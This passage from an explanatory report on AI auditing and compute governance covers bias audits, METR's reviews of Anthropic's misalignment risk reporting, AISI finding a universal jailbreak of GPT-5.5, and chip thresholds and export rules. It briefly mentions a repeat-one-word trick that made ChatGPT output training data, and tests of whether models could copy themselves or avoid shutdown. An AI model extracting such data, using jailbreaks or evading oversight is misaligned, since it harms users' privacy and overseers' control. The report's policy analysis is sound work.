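*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The companies received their results before publication. In computer security, too, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor first.

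Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, checked whether naming the companies had made any difference. In August 2018 they ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products, and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
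| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and the gap between groups had narrowed in each. Amazon's software still misjudged 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity mattered, since the industry as a whole had not reached the same level. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for those two companies. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% in 2017, it would have improved about as much as IBM without being named. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, so some of their progress may not have carried over to photographs less uniform than official portraits.

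Amazon disputed the findings, and nobody could force it to act on them. It didn't suspend police use of its face-recognition product until June 2020, during national protests over police violence. By then many critics had stopped asking for a more accurate product, because software that recognises everyone equally well is also more useful for surveillance. An audit of error rates can't settle whether the police should have the software.

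### Rules for outside auditors

Raji's next work on audits dealt with the organisations behind the software. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) set out how a company could audit its own system before launch and produce documents at each stage that a later reviewer could check. Raji wrote it with Andrew Smart, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others, many of them at Google. An internal team can see far more than outsiders can, but it works for the company whose product it is judging.

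In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues considered outside auditors, who don't work for the company they audit. They compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that requiring audits would achieve little without rules on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens afterwards. They suggested a national incident-reporting system to help decide what to audit, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and arrange their access.

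The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally picked and paid the people who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how they randomly assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Although AI companies differ from industrial plants, auditors they pick and pay have much the same incentive to please the client.

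Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, but the law leaves the details loose. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. It also lets employers judge whether their tools are covered. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders can't tell which.

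### From capability tests to company audits

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help, and found that it could not. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) disclosed that the team had tested early versions, could not fine-tune them and never had access to the final version, whose improvements might have affected the result. The team later became METR.

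Raji and Buolamwini wanted their bias audit to measure how often a product failed, while METR usually wants to show that a model can't do something, so its tests have to be harder than the model can manage. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's clumsy choices in an open-ended research task, and partly on a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

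Three months later, METR relied much more on Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before they both published it. When a model is too capable for the available tests, an evaluator has little choice but to examine the developer's evidence, and the work begins to resemble an audit of the company.

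METR had already tried this on a larger scale. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside those companies could start operating outside their developers' control. Such agents can cause trouble months before any product goes on sale, so a test at release may come too late. METR (2026) has since argued for periodic assessments of whole companies instead of a test of each model at launch.

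Brundage's institute AVERI wants to turn such exercises into a profession. Its launch paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest resembles the outside testing companies already arrange, with limited time and access. The highest involves continuous checks that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors and would be strong enough to support a treaty between governments that don't trust each other. The levels are meant to help readers judge how much confidence an audit deserves. At the moment a company can call almost any outside review "independent", regardless of how much time and access the reviewers had.

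AVERI has also worked on legislation. In April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it endorsed an Illinois bill that would have outsiders verify whether developers comply with their own safety policies. This would give auditors a definite standard to check, but each company would write its own. If a company's policy never mentioned discrimination, the auditor would have no reason to look for it.

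### Joint work on access and legal protection

People from the two traditions were already writing together in 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, had 59 authors, including Helen Toner; Elizabeth Barnes, who went on to lead METR; and Heidy Khlaaf, later of the AI Now Institute. They observed that AI companies had published plenty of ethical principles but given outsiders few ways to check whether the companies followed them, and they proposed ten mechanisms for checking. One was "bias and safety bounties", payments to anyone who finds either kind of fault. They were more tentative about third-party auditing, and recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund it.

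The two sides cooperated more on the question of access. Most outside testers have had black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, argued that auditors also need white-box access, to the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access, to training data, documents and the results of internal tests. An auditor who can fine-tune a model may find that it has a dangerous skill it normally refuses to use. The co-authors included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and they presented the paper at the ethics camp's FAccT conference.

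How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Raji and Buolamwini had only black-box access, but 271 portraits were enough to estimate Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women at 31%, plus or minus about 5.5 points. Showing that a failure is very rare is much harder. If testers send a model 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and see no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, or one in a thousand. If people use the model ten million times a day, that result is still compatible with 10,000 failures a day. The limit also doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose prompts at random.

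Bias auditors sometimes need the deeper access too. If a hiring tool rejects too many women, auditors can detect the pattern by testing the tool from outside, but they may need the training data or the instructions a manager gave to find the cause. So both camps have reason to want laws that give auditors access to companies' records.

Many testers have no agreement with the AI company whose system they test, and companies' terms of use often forbid what testers have to do, such as trying to get round safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. This would protect testers, whereas the safe harbours GovAI recommends protect companies that report their own incidents. Co-author Reid Southen, a film artist,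 had lost accounts with the image generator Midjourney while testing whether it reproduced copyrighted film stills. Raji signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, turned to what testers should do with the flaws they find. It proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports on a broad range of flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports is important because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. One such flaw came to light in 2023, when researchers found that ChatGPT, if told to repeat a single word forever, would eventually produce chunks of its training data, including some people's contact details. A privacy campaigner and a security engineer would both have wanted to see a report of that flaw.

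The 34 co-authors came from many parts of the field and included Alondra Nelson, Rumman Chowdhury, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The system they proposed would take reports on all flaws, so they did not have to agree on which were worst. Companies would still have to decide which to fix first.

Legal protection doesn't guarantee that testers can get the evidence they need. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. Nobody outside could tell how much the agents had copied from existing software. Kapoor had helped write both safe-harbour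 proposals, but a promise not to sue would not have helped here, because outside researchers needed the logs.

### Five choices

Anyone who designs an audit has to decide what to examine, which harms to look for, what access to demand, who sees the result and what follows from failure. The two traditions have tended to answer differently:

| Choice | Bias audits | Frontier audits |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | A product in use and the organisation using it | A model, its safeguards and its developer |
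| Harms | Errors and unequal treatment of people today | Weapons, hacking, theft of models, loss of control |
| Access | The public product, plus a legal right to records where one exists | Confidential documents, staff and unreleased models |
| Who sees the result | The public, usually after notice to the company | The company first, then the public in edited form |
| What follows from failure | Bad publicity, and sometimes legal action | Fixes or a delay, if the company agrees |

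The disagreement about publicity is partly practical. Raji and Buolamwini could put pressure on the companies only by embarrassing them, so a confidential result would have been useless. A frontier auditor who published a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model would help attackers. But a company can use the same argument to hide a result that is merely embarrassing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues accept that many details will stay secret, which makes the auditor's independence more important because readers must take so much on trust.

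The choice of harms is less fixed than the table implies. AVERI's proposal covers information security and the effects of AI on society as well as misuse and unintended behaviour. An auditor who checked whether a company could protect its users' conversations from theft would be dealing with a privacy harm, even if the job was described only as security. The method also allows frontier auditors to test for discrimination. Whether they do depends on who writes their instructions, which in 2026 was mostly companies and security officials.

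### METR's October review

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks from three sources: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

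In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would allow it to detect a rise in risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

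This kind of verdict is useful, and it is very different from a pass. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would miss that METR's reason for agreeing gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their October 2026 review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. METR had more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it read drafts, received written answers and interviewed staff. Anthropic also had the right to veto the 2026 review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for not vetoing a harsh review, but readers can't see the reviews that companies do veto.

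METR had more access for its next assignment, the November study of AI research at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the best evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's own early-warning thresholds. The October reviewers had published everything they saw, which was little. The November team saw far more but had to ask readers to trust conclusions based partly on evidence it couldn't publish. This trade-off has attracted less criticism than METR's funding, although it would remain even if nobody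 had doubts about the donors.

METR's reviews can change what a company writes. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version of its February risk report, and published both its original review and a revised one. METR has less influence over what a company does. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejected the comparison because a bank supervisor works for a government that can give the bank orders. METR can only publish its disagreement, within the terms it has negotiated, and hope that someone acts on it.

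### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

Britain's AISI works for a government, but this gave it little advantage in April 2026, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5. AISI found it to be the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to give the public a version that refuses worrying requests, so the safeguards mattered a great deal.

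AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI responded that it had fixed the problem. It said other outside testers it had brought in had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious hacking jailbreak. AISI could not run the tests that would have verified this. As Transformer put it, the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

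OpenAI may well have been right, and it had other defences, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. But three years after the GPT-4 tests, government scientists were again examining something other than the finished product. The audit found a serious fault and the company acted on it, which is more than Amazon did at first in 2019. But there was no second test. Raji and Buolamwini could measure whether Microsoft had improved because anyone could use the new version and the question was simple. AISI needed time with the final configuration before release, which it has no legal right to demand.

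### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that included independent audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they agreed to outside evaluation, a board committee to review progress, and controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and stop the models from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

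In December, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

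The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, so an auditor who starts promptly will have little to audit against except the company's own promises. A new auditor could spend January learning how the company works. It could perhaps also influence the standards, but financial auditors try to avoid judging compliance with rules they helped write.

The companies also hire their own auditors. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when the plants no longer chose them, a central fund paid them and someone rechecked their work. The accord's dated commitments include none of these safeguards. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold none of its equity is only a partial substitute. When Anthropic announced METR's new access, it also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations,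 including Hugging Face. The remaining signatories need only sign a contract by 31 December to meet their commitment.

### Discrimination, labour and privacy

None of these three exercises was meant to look for discrimination. METR reviewed a section on catastrophic misalignment. AISI, which no longer works on bias, was testing safeguards against hacking. The accord refers to capabilities, alignment and hacking, and *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported that the timetable for controls would cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and much of American privacy enforcement.

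These audits give privacy some incidental protection. A model that refuses to help hackers is less likely to help one steal medical records, and an auditor who finds an agent breaking into outside systems has found a threat to any personal data those systems hold. But the audits don't cover what data a company lawfully collects from its own users, or whether it had permission to train on that data.

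Labour is even further outside the scope of these audits. The same issue of Transformer that led with GPT-5.5 also reported that Sama, an outsourcing firm that labels data and moderates content, had dismissed more than 1,000 workers in Kenya. Sama had lost a contract with Meta after reports that its staff had viewed private scenes filmed by Meta's smart glasses. Meta has signed the accord, but an auditor could certify all its models as safe from hackers without learning anything about those workers or the people they watched, because the evidence is in contracts and staff interviews, which model tests don't include.

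A test for discrimination would be the easiest of the three to add. A tester with early access to a model could take 1,000 real CVs, change only the names to suggest a different sex or ethnic group, and compare the scores the model gives them. This needs only black-box access, and METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 would have been ample. The test would not cover what an employer later builds with the model, which is why Raji's line of work studies products once they are in use. But it would find some faults before release at little cost, and the accord's wording allows any of the six companies to ask its new auditor to run it.

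## Why do different groups want to govern computing power?

Auditors can examine a model only if they know it exists. A developer can choose not to announce a training run, but it is hard to hide a building where thousands of chips spend weeks training a frontier model and use an enormous amount of electricity. This is one reason governments have taken up compute governance, or policy on computing power.

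*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues at length that compute could help governments regulate AI. Its 19 co-authors included Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI; Markus Anderljung of GovAI; the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio; and the economist Diane Coyle. They accepted this argument but differed widely over which compute policies were desirable.

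### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and concluded that governments could control compute most easily. Large training runs are detectable because they need large data centres. A data centre like the one that trained GPT-4 probably has a capacity of more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Chips are also excludable, meaning whoever holds them can stop other people from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them. Nobody can stop people from using a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one is.

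Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for manufacturing advanced chips for other companies. Nvidia has had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which are used for most AI work. A government with influence over these three companies has some influence over almost everyone who trains a large model.

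But finding the chips doesn't reveal how they are used. A satellite photograph can show a data centre without showing whether it trains language models or stores email. A determined government could also hide a data centre by building it underground.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues described three things a government could do with this control. First, it could see who is training what. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could check their customers' identities as banks do and report very large jobs. Chipmakers and resellers could record every transfer of an advanced chip in an international registry. A regulator might also learn what a cluster of chips is for without reading anyone's data, because serving customers requires constant internet traffic, while training a model mostly involves reading data from nearby storage.

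Governments could also allocate compute, as they already do when they subsidise computers for universities or refuse to sell chips to a rival. They could slow the whole field by limiting how many AI chips factories produce each year, but Sastry and colleagues warned that a quota would raise prices and hurt the people who already struggle to afford chips. Another idea was a reserve, like a national oil reserve, that would buy most of the best chips and release them gradually, though this would give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

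The ideas for enforcement are the least developed. Manufacturers could limit how many chips a buyer can connect, or make chips that can be disabled remotely. Several parties could hold keys to a cluster, so that nobody could start a risky training run alone. Sastry and colleagues cautioned that some compute policies still needed fundamental research, and that careless ones could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommended excluding small-scale computing from such policies.

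### Estimating a training run

Laws have so far relied on a simpler measure, the total number of calculations in a training run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For most language models the standard estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in two operations, a multiplication and an addition to a running total. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

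Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but well under half of the 10^26 that American measures have used.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives this rule and also uses a second, hardware-based method from the EU's guidance. This method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one small job, 16 chips with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second ran for just under three hours at 30% of that speed, which comes to about 1.15 × 10^20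 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 2,000 chips would take about 86 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 20,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time. A regulator who doubts a developer's figure can therefore check it against the size of the cluster.

### How many models cross each line

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but his successor revoked the order. California and New York have since put the 10^26 threshold into law. California also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, according to the California Department of Technology.

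Many developers don't publish enough detail for an exact count, so the 2026 figures are forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made theirs in April 2025:

| Training compute | Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 77 (51 to 119) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12 to 38) |

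The two models in the bottom row are xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI could not give a figure for several other models, including OpenAI's o3.

Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. They divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The method reproduced earlier counts fairly well, though some of its inputs came from only six years of data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar estimate for the higher threshold, about 30 models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, put only "a handful" above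 10^26 in May 2026, but relied on sources from 2025.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed the American one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

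Legislators could instead use a moving threshold, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest so far. Kumar and Manning expected that to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which an agency could plan for. Whether a moving threshold makes sense depends on where the danger comes from. A model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if its training run is by then too small for the rule to cover.

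### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the amount of training is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because the link between the two is poorly understood and keeps changing. She therefore considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. They can also fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used to train the original.

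Developers can also get around a threshold by using more compute when people use the model, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model that works this way might need only 10^24 FLOP of training, which is below both the European and the American thresholds, to gain an ability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times more compute, because the gains level off until researchers find better methods. It also explains that legislators can't easily add this extra compute to the total, because the amount depends on how someone uses the model, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

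Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call thresholds "one tool among many" and want regulators to study combining them with tests of a model's capabilities and counts of its users. On this view, a threshold is only a first filter that officials use to choose which models to examine. Its one advantage over tests is that officials can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

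That answers only half of Hooker's objection. An examiner can test a harmless model above the threshold and then leave it alone, with some burden on the developer, but never sees a dangerous model below it. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. Sexton notes that the California and New York laws have no explicit equivalent.

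Many ethics researchers think even a perfect filter for dangerous abilities would target the wrong thing. Biased hiring software and the face-recognition systems that New York's law leaves out both take far too little compute to train to cross any threshold that spares universities and small businesses. Lawmakers who start with compute have therefore already chosen which harms to cover.

### Safety researchers and the checkpoint before training

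Safety researchers want to govern compute mainly so that governments can step in before a dangerous model exists. Sastry and colleagues argued that rules on the use of AI are not enough on their own. Once a developer has trained a model, a copy can run on relatively little hardware, thieves can steal it, and it can cause damage inside the company before its release.

Researchers disagree about how much computing power a training run should use before it is restricted or banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. The strictest, Scher's, would license or monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24. Al Ramiah's would ban it above 10^25. Miotti's and Anthony Aguirre's would both license or monitor it above 10^25 and ban it above 10^27. The highest threshold for a ban is therefore a thousand times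 the lowest. Two of the four proposals would have banned the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone has been able to download since 2024.

Some proposals also limit the size of clusters, regardless of what they are used for. In Scher's proposal, licensing or monitoring starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips from 2022. Many university laboratories would need permission, or would at least have to accept inspections.

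### Security analysts and chip exports

Security analysts are more interested in who has the chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began imposing controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

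A Chinese company that couldn't import American chips could still rent them in a third country. Before officials closed this gap in the controls, a 2026 rule in the Federal Register already required companies applying for certain export licences to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much compute have 90 days to get a licence.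 The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

"Significant" means a total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 30% of their top speed, these chips would take about 17 months to reach even the EU's 10^25 threshold. The American rule therefore covers much more than frontier training. A Chinese company could exceed the limit just by renting chips to answer its customers' questions.

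Safety researchers can use some of the same measures, because a cloud company that has to find out who owns its customers is better prepared to report a dangerous training run. But the rule doesn't depend on what the customer is training. It would cover a Chinese hospital group that rented enough chips to read X-rays, while an American developer wouldn't need a licence from BIS to train a model, however dangerous.

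### Competition, energy and public access

Many researchers close to the ethics camp worry about the short list of suppliers that Sastry and colleagues consider convenient. *Computational Power and AI* (2023), which Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West wrote for the AI Now Institute, treats this concentration as a problem for competition policy. If a handful of companies own the scarcest input to AI, they can influence who else develops it.

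Ownership has become more concentrated since then. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent chips to companies that compete with their own AI products.

Energy is another concern. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, eleven times the 100 megawatts that counted as large in 2023. Sastry and colleagues suggested that reports on compute use could also help officials weigh the environmental cost of AI. But training thresholds are poorly suited to this. If Kumar and Manning are right that training released models takes only 40% of AI compute, a law that counts only that training will miss most of the electricity. People who live near a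 data centre need to know its total power and water use, not just the share that goes to training.

These aims can also conflict. More efficient training uses less electricity per model, but the law firm Cravath (2026) notes that it may make FLOP thresholds less relevant, since capable models will fall below them.

Public access means giving universities, charities and small companies compute they could not otherwise afford. The California law with the 10^26 threshold also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that will probably be part of the University of California. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the consortium's first plan. Safety researchers have little reason to oppose public access, and Sastry and colleagues supported it on the condition that someone oversee what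 the recipients do.

### When the policies conflict

The three groups' aims conflict most directly over the number of suppliers. A chip registry is practical because so few companies make advanced chips. If competition authorities succeeded in creating twenty chipmakers and a hundred cloud companies, prices would probably fall and no single company could shut out a rival, but inspectors would have many more companies to inspect. Someone who wants computing power to be easy to monitor therefore has a reason to keep the market concentrated, even if they dislike the companies that profit from it.

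Licensing creates a similar problem. Deborah Raji objected in 2023 that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and her objection is strongest when the threshold is low. At a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, only companies that can afford an enormous cluster would need a licence, and the paperwork would cost them very little compared with the chips. At 10^22 FLOP, a university group would need one too. So safety researchers who want low thresholds because algorithms keep improving have a harder objection to answer than those who would regulate only the largest training runs.

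The November export rule shows how security policy can concentrate the market. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, although the exporters must report the transactions. A Brazilian cloud company must wait for a licence, while Amazon or Microsoft can bring the same chips into Brazil without one. The rule may well reduce smuggling, but it also gives an advantage to companies that already hold most of the world's AI compute and leaves Brazilian researchers more dependent on them.

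Sastry and colleagues anticipated this in general terms. They wanted richer countries to help poorer ones get compute, possibly by reserving some existing capacity for them at a discount. But they acknowledged that governments may prefer to keep chips in countries that can prevent misuse, and that these countries tend to be rich.

Security and safety aims conflict over China. A worldwide limit on training would need China's agreement, but export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the United States and its allies will lose much of the control over supply that made compute attractive to regulators. Sastry and colleagues listed this "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. A security analyst may accept that risk in return for several years' lead, but a safety researcher who hopes to use chips to verify a treaty one day could lose that option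 permanently.

All three groups can support reporting, but they may disagree about who should read the reports. A safety researcher wants officials to learn about a large training run before it starts, and a security analyst wants them to know if the customer is Chinese. A confidential file would serve both. Sastry and colleagues warned that such a file would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, which is a good reason to keep it secret. But researchers who study market power or electricity use usually work outside government, so figures that only officials may see are of little use to them. Publishing yearly totals for each company and site, without details of individual training runs, would give outsiders most of what they need at less risk.

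## What happened when both sides took positions on California's AI bills?

Many of the ideas in California's AI bills had already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from July 2023, four months after the pause letter. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons why the most capable models might need their own rules: a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse once the public has it, and copies can spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report their work, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. At a minimum, a developer would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results and keep checking afterwards.

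The paper had 24 authors, from organizations including GovAI, CNAS, CLTR and several universities. Eight, including Miles Brundage and Sara Hooker, listed affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. The paper suggested using training compute as a first way to identify frontier models, though Hooker is now a critic of compute thresholds. A note on the first page said that being an author did not mean endorsing every claim. No author listed an affiliation with AI Now or a similar ethics-camp institute. When Deborah Raji objected that autumn that licensing would entrench the largest companies, she could point out that some of their staff had helped propose it.

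Critics also dislike the word "frontier", partly because they think it flatters the companies with the largest models and steers regulators towards harms that have not happened yet. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) uses the term while noting that Helfrich has criticised it. The definition Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023 lends some support to both complaints. It covered "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but left out narrow systems, however dangerous. They thought more targeted laws should deal with systems such as one designed for drug discovery, which proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers made it look for poisons in an experiment.

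They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law. They also wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that frontier regulation would complement that work. But a legislature with little time may pass only the frontier regulation.

### What SB 1047 required

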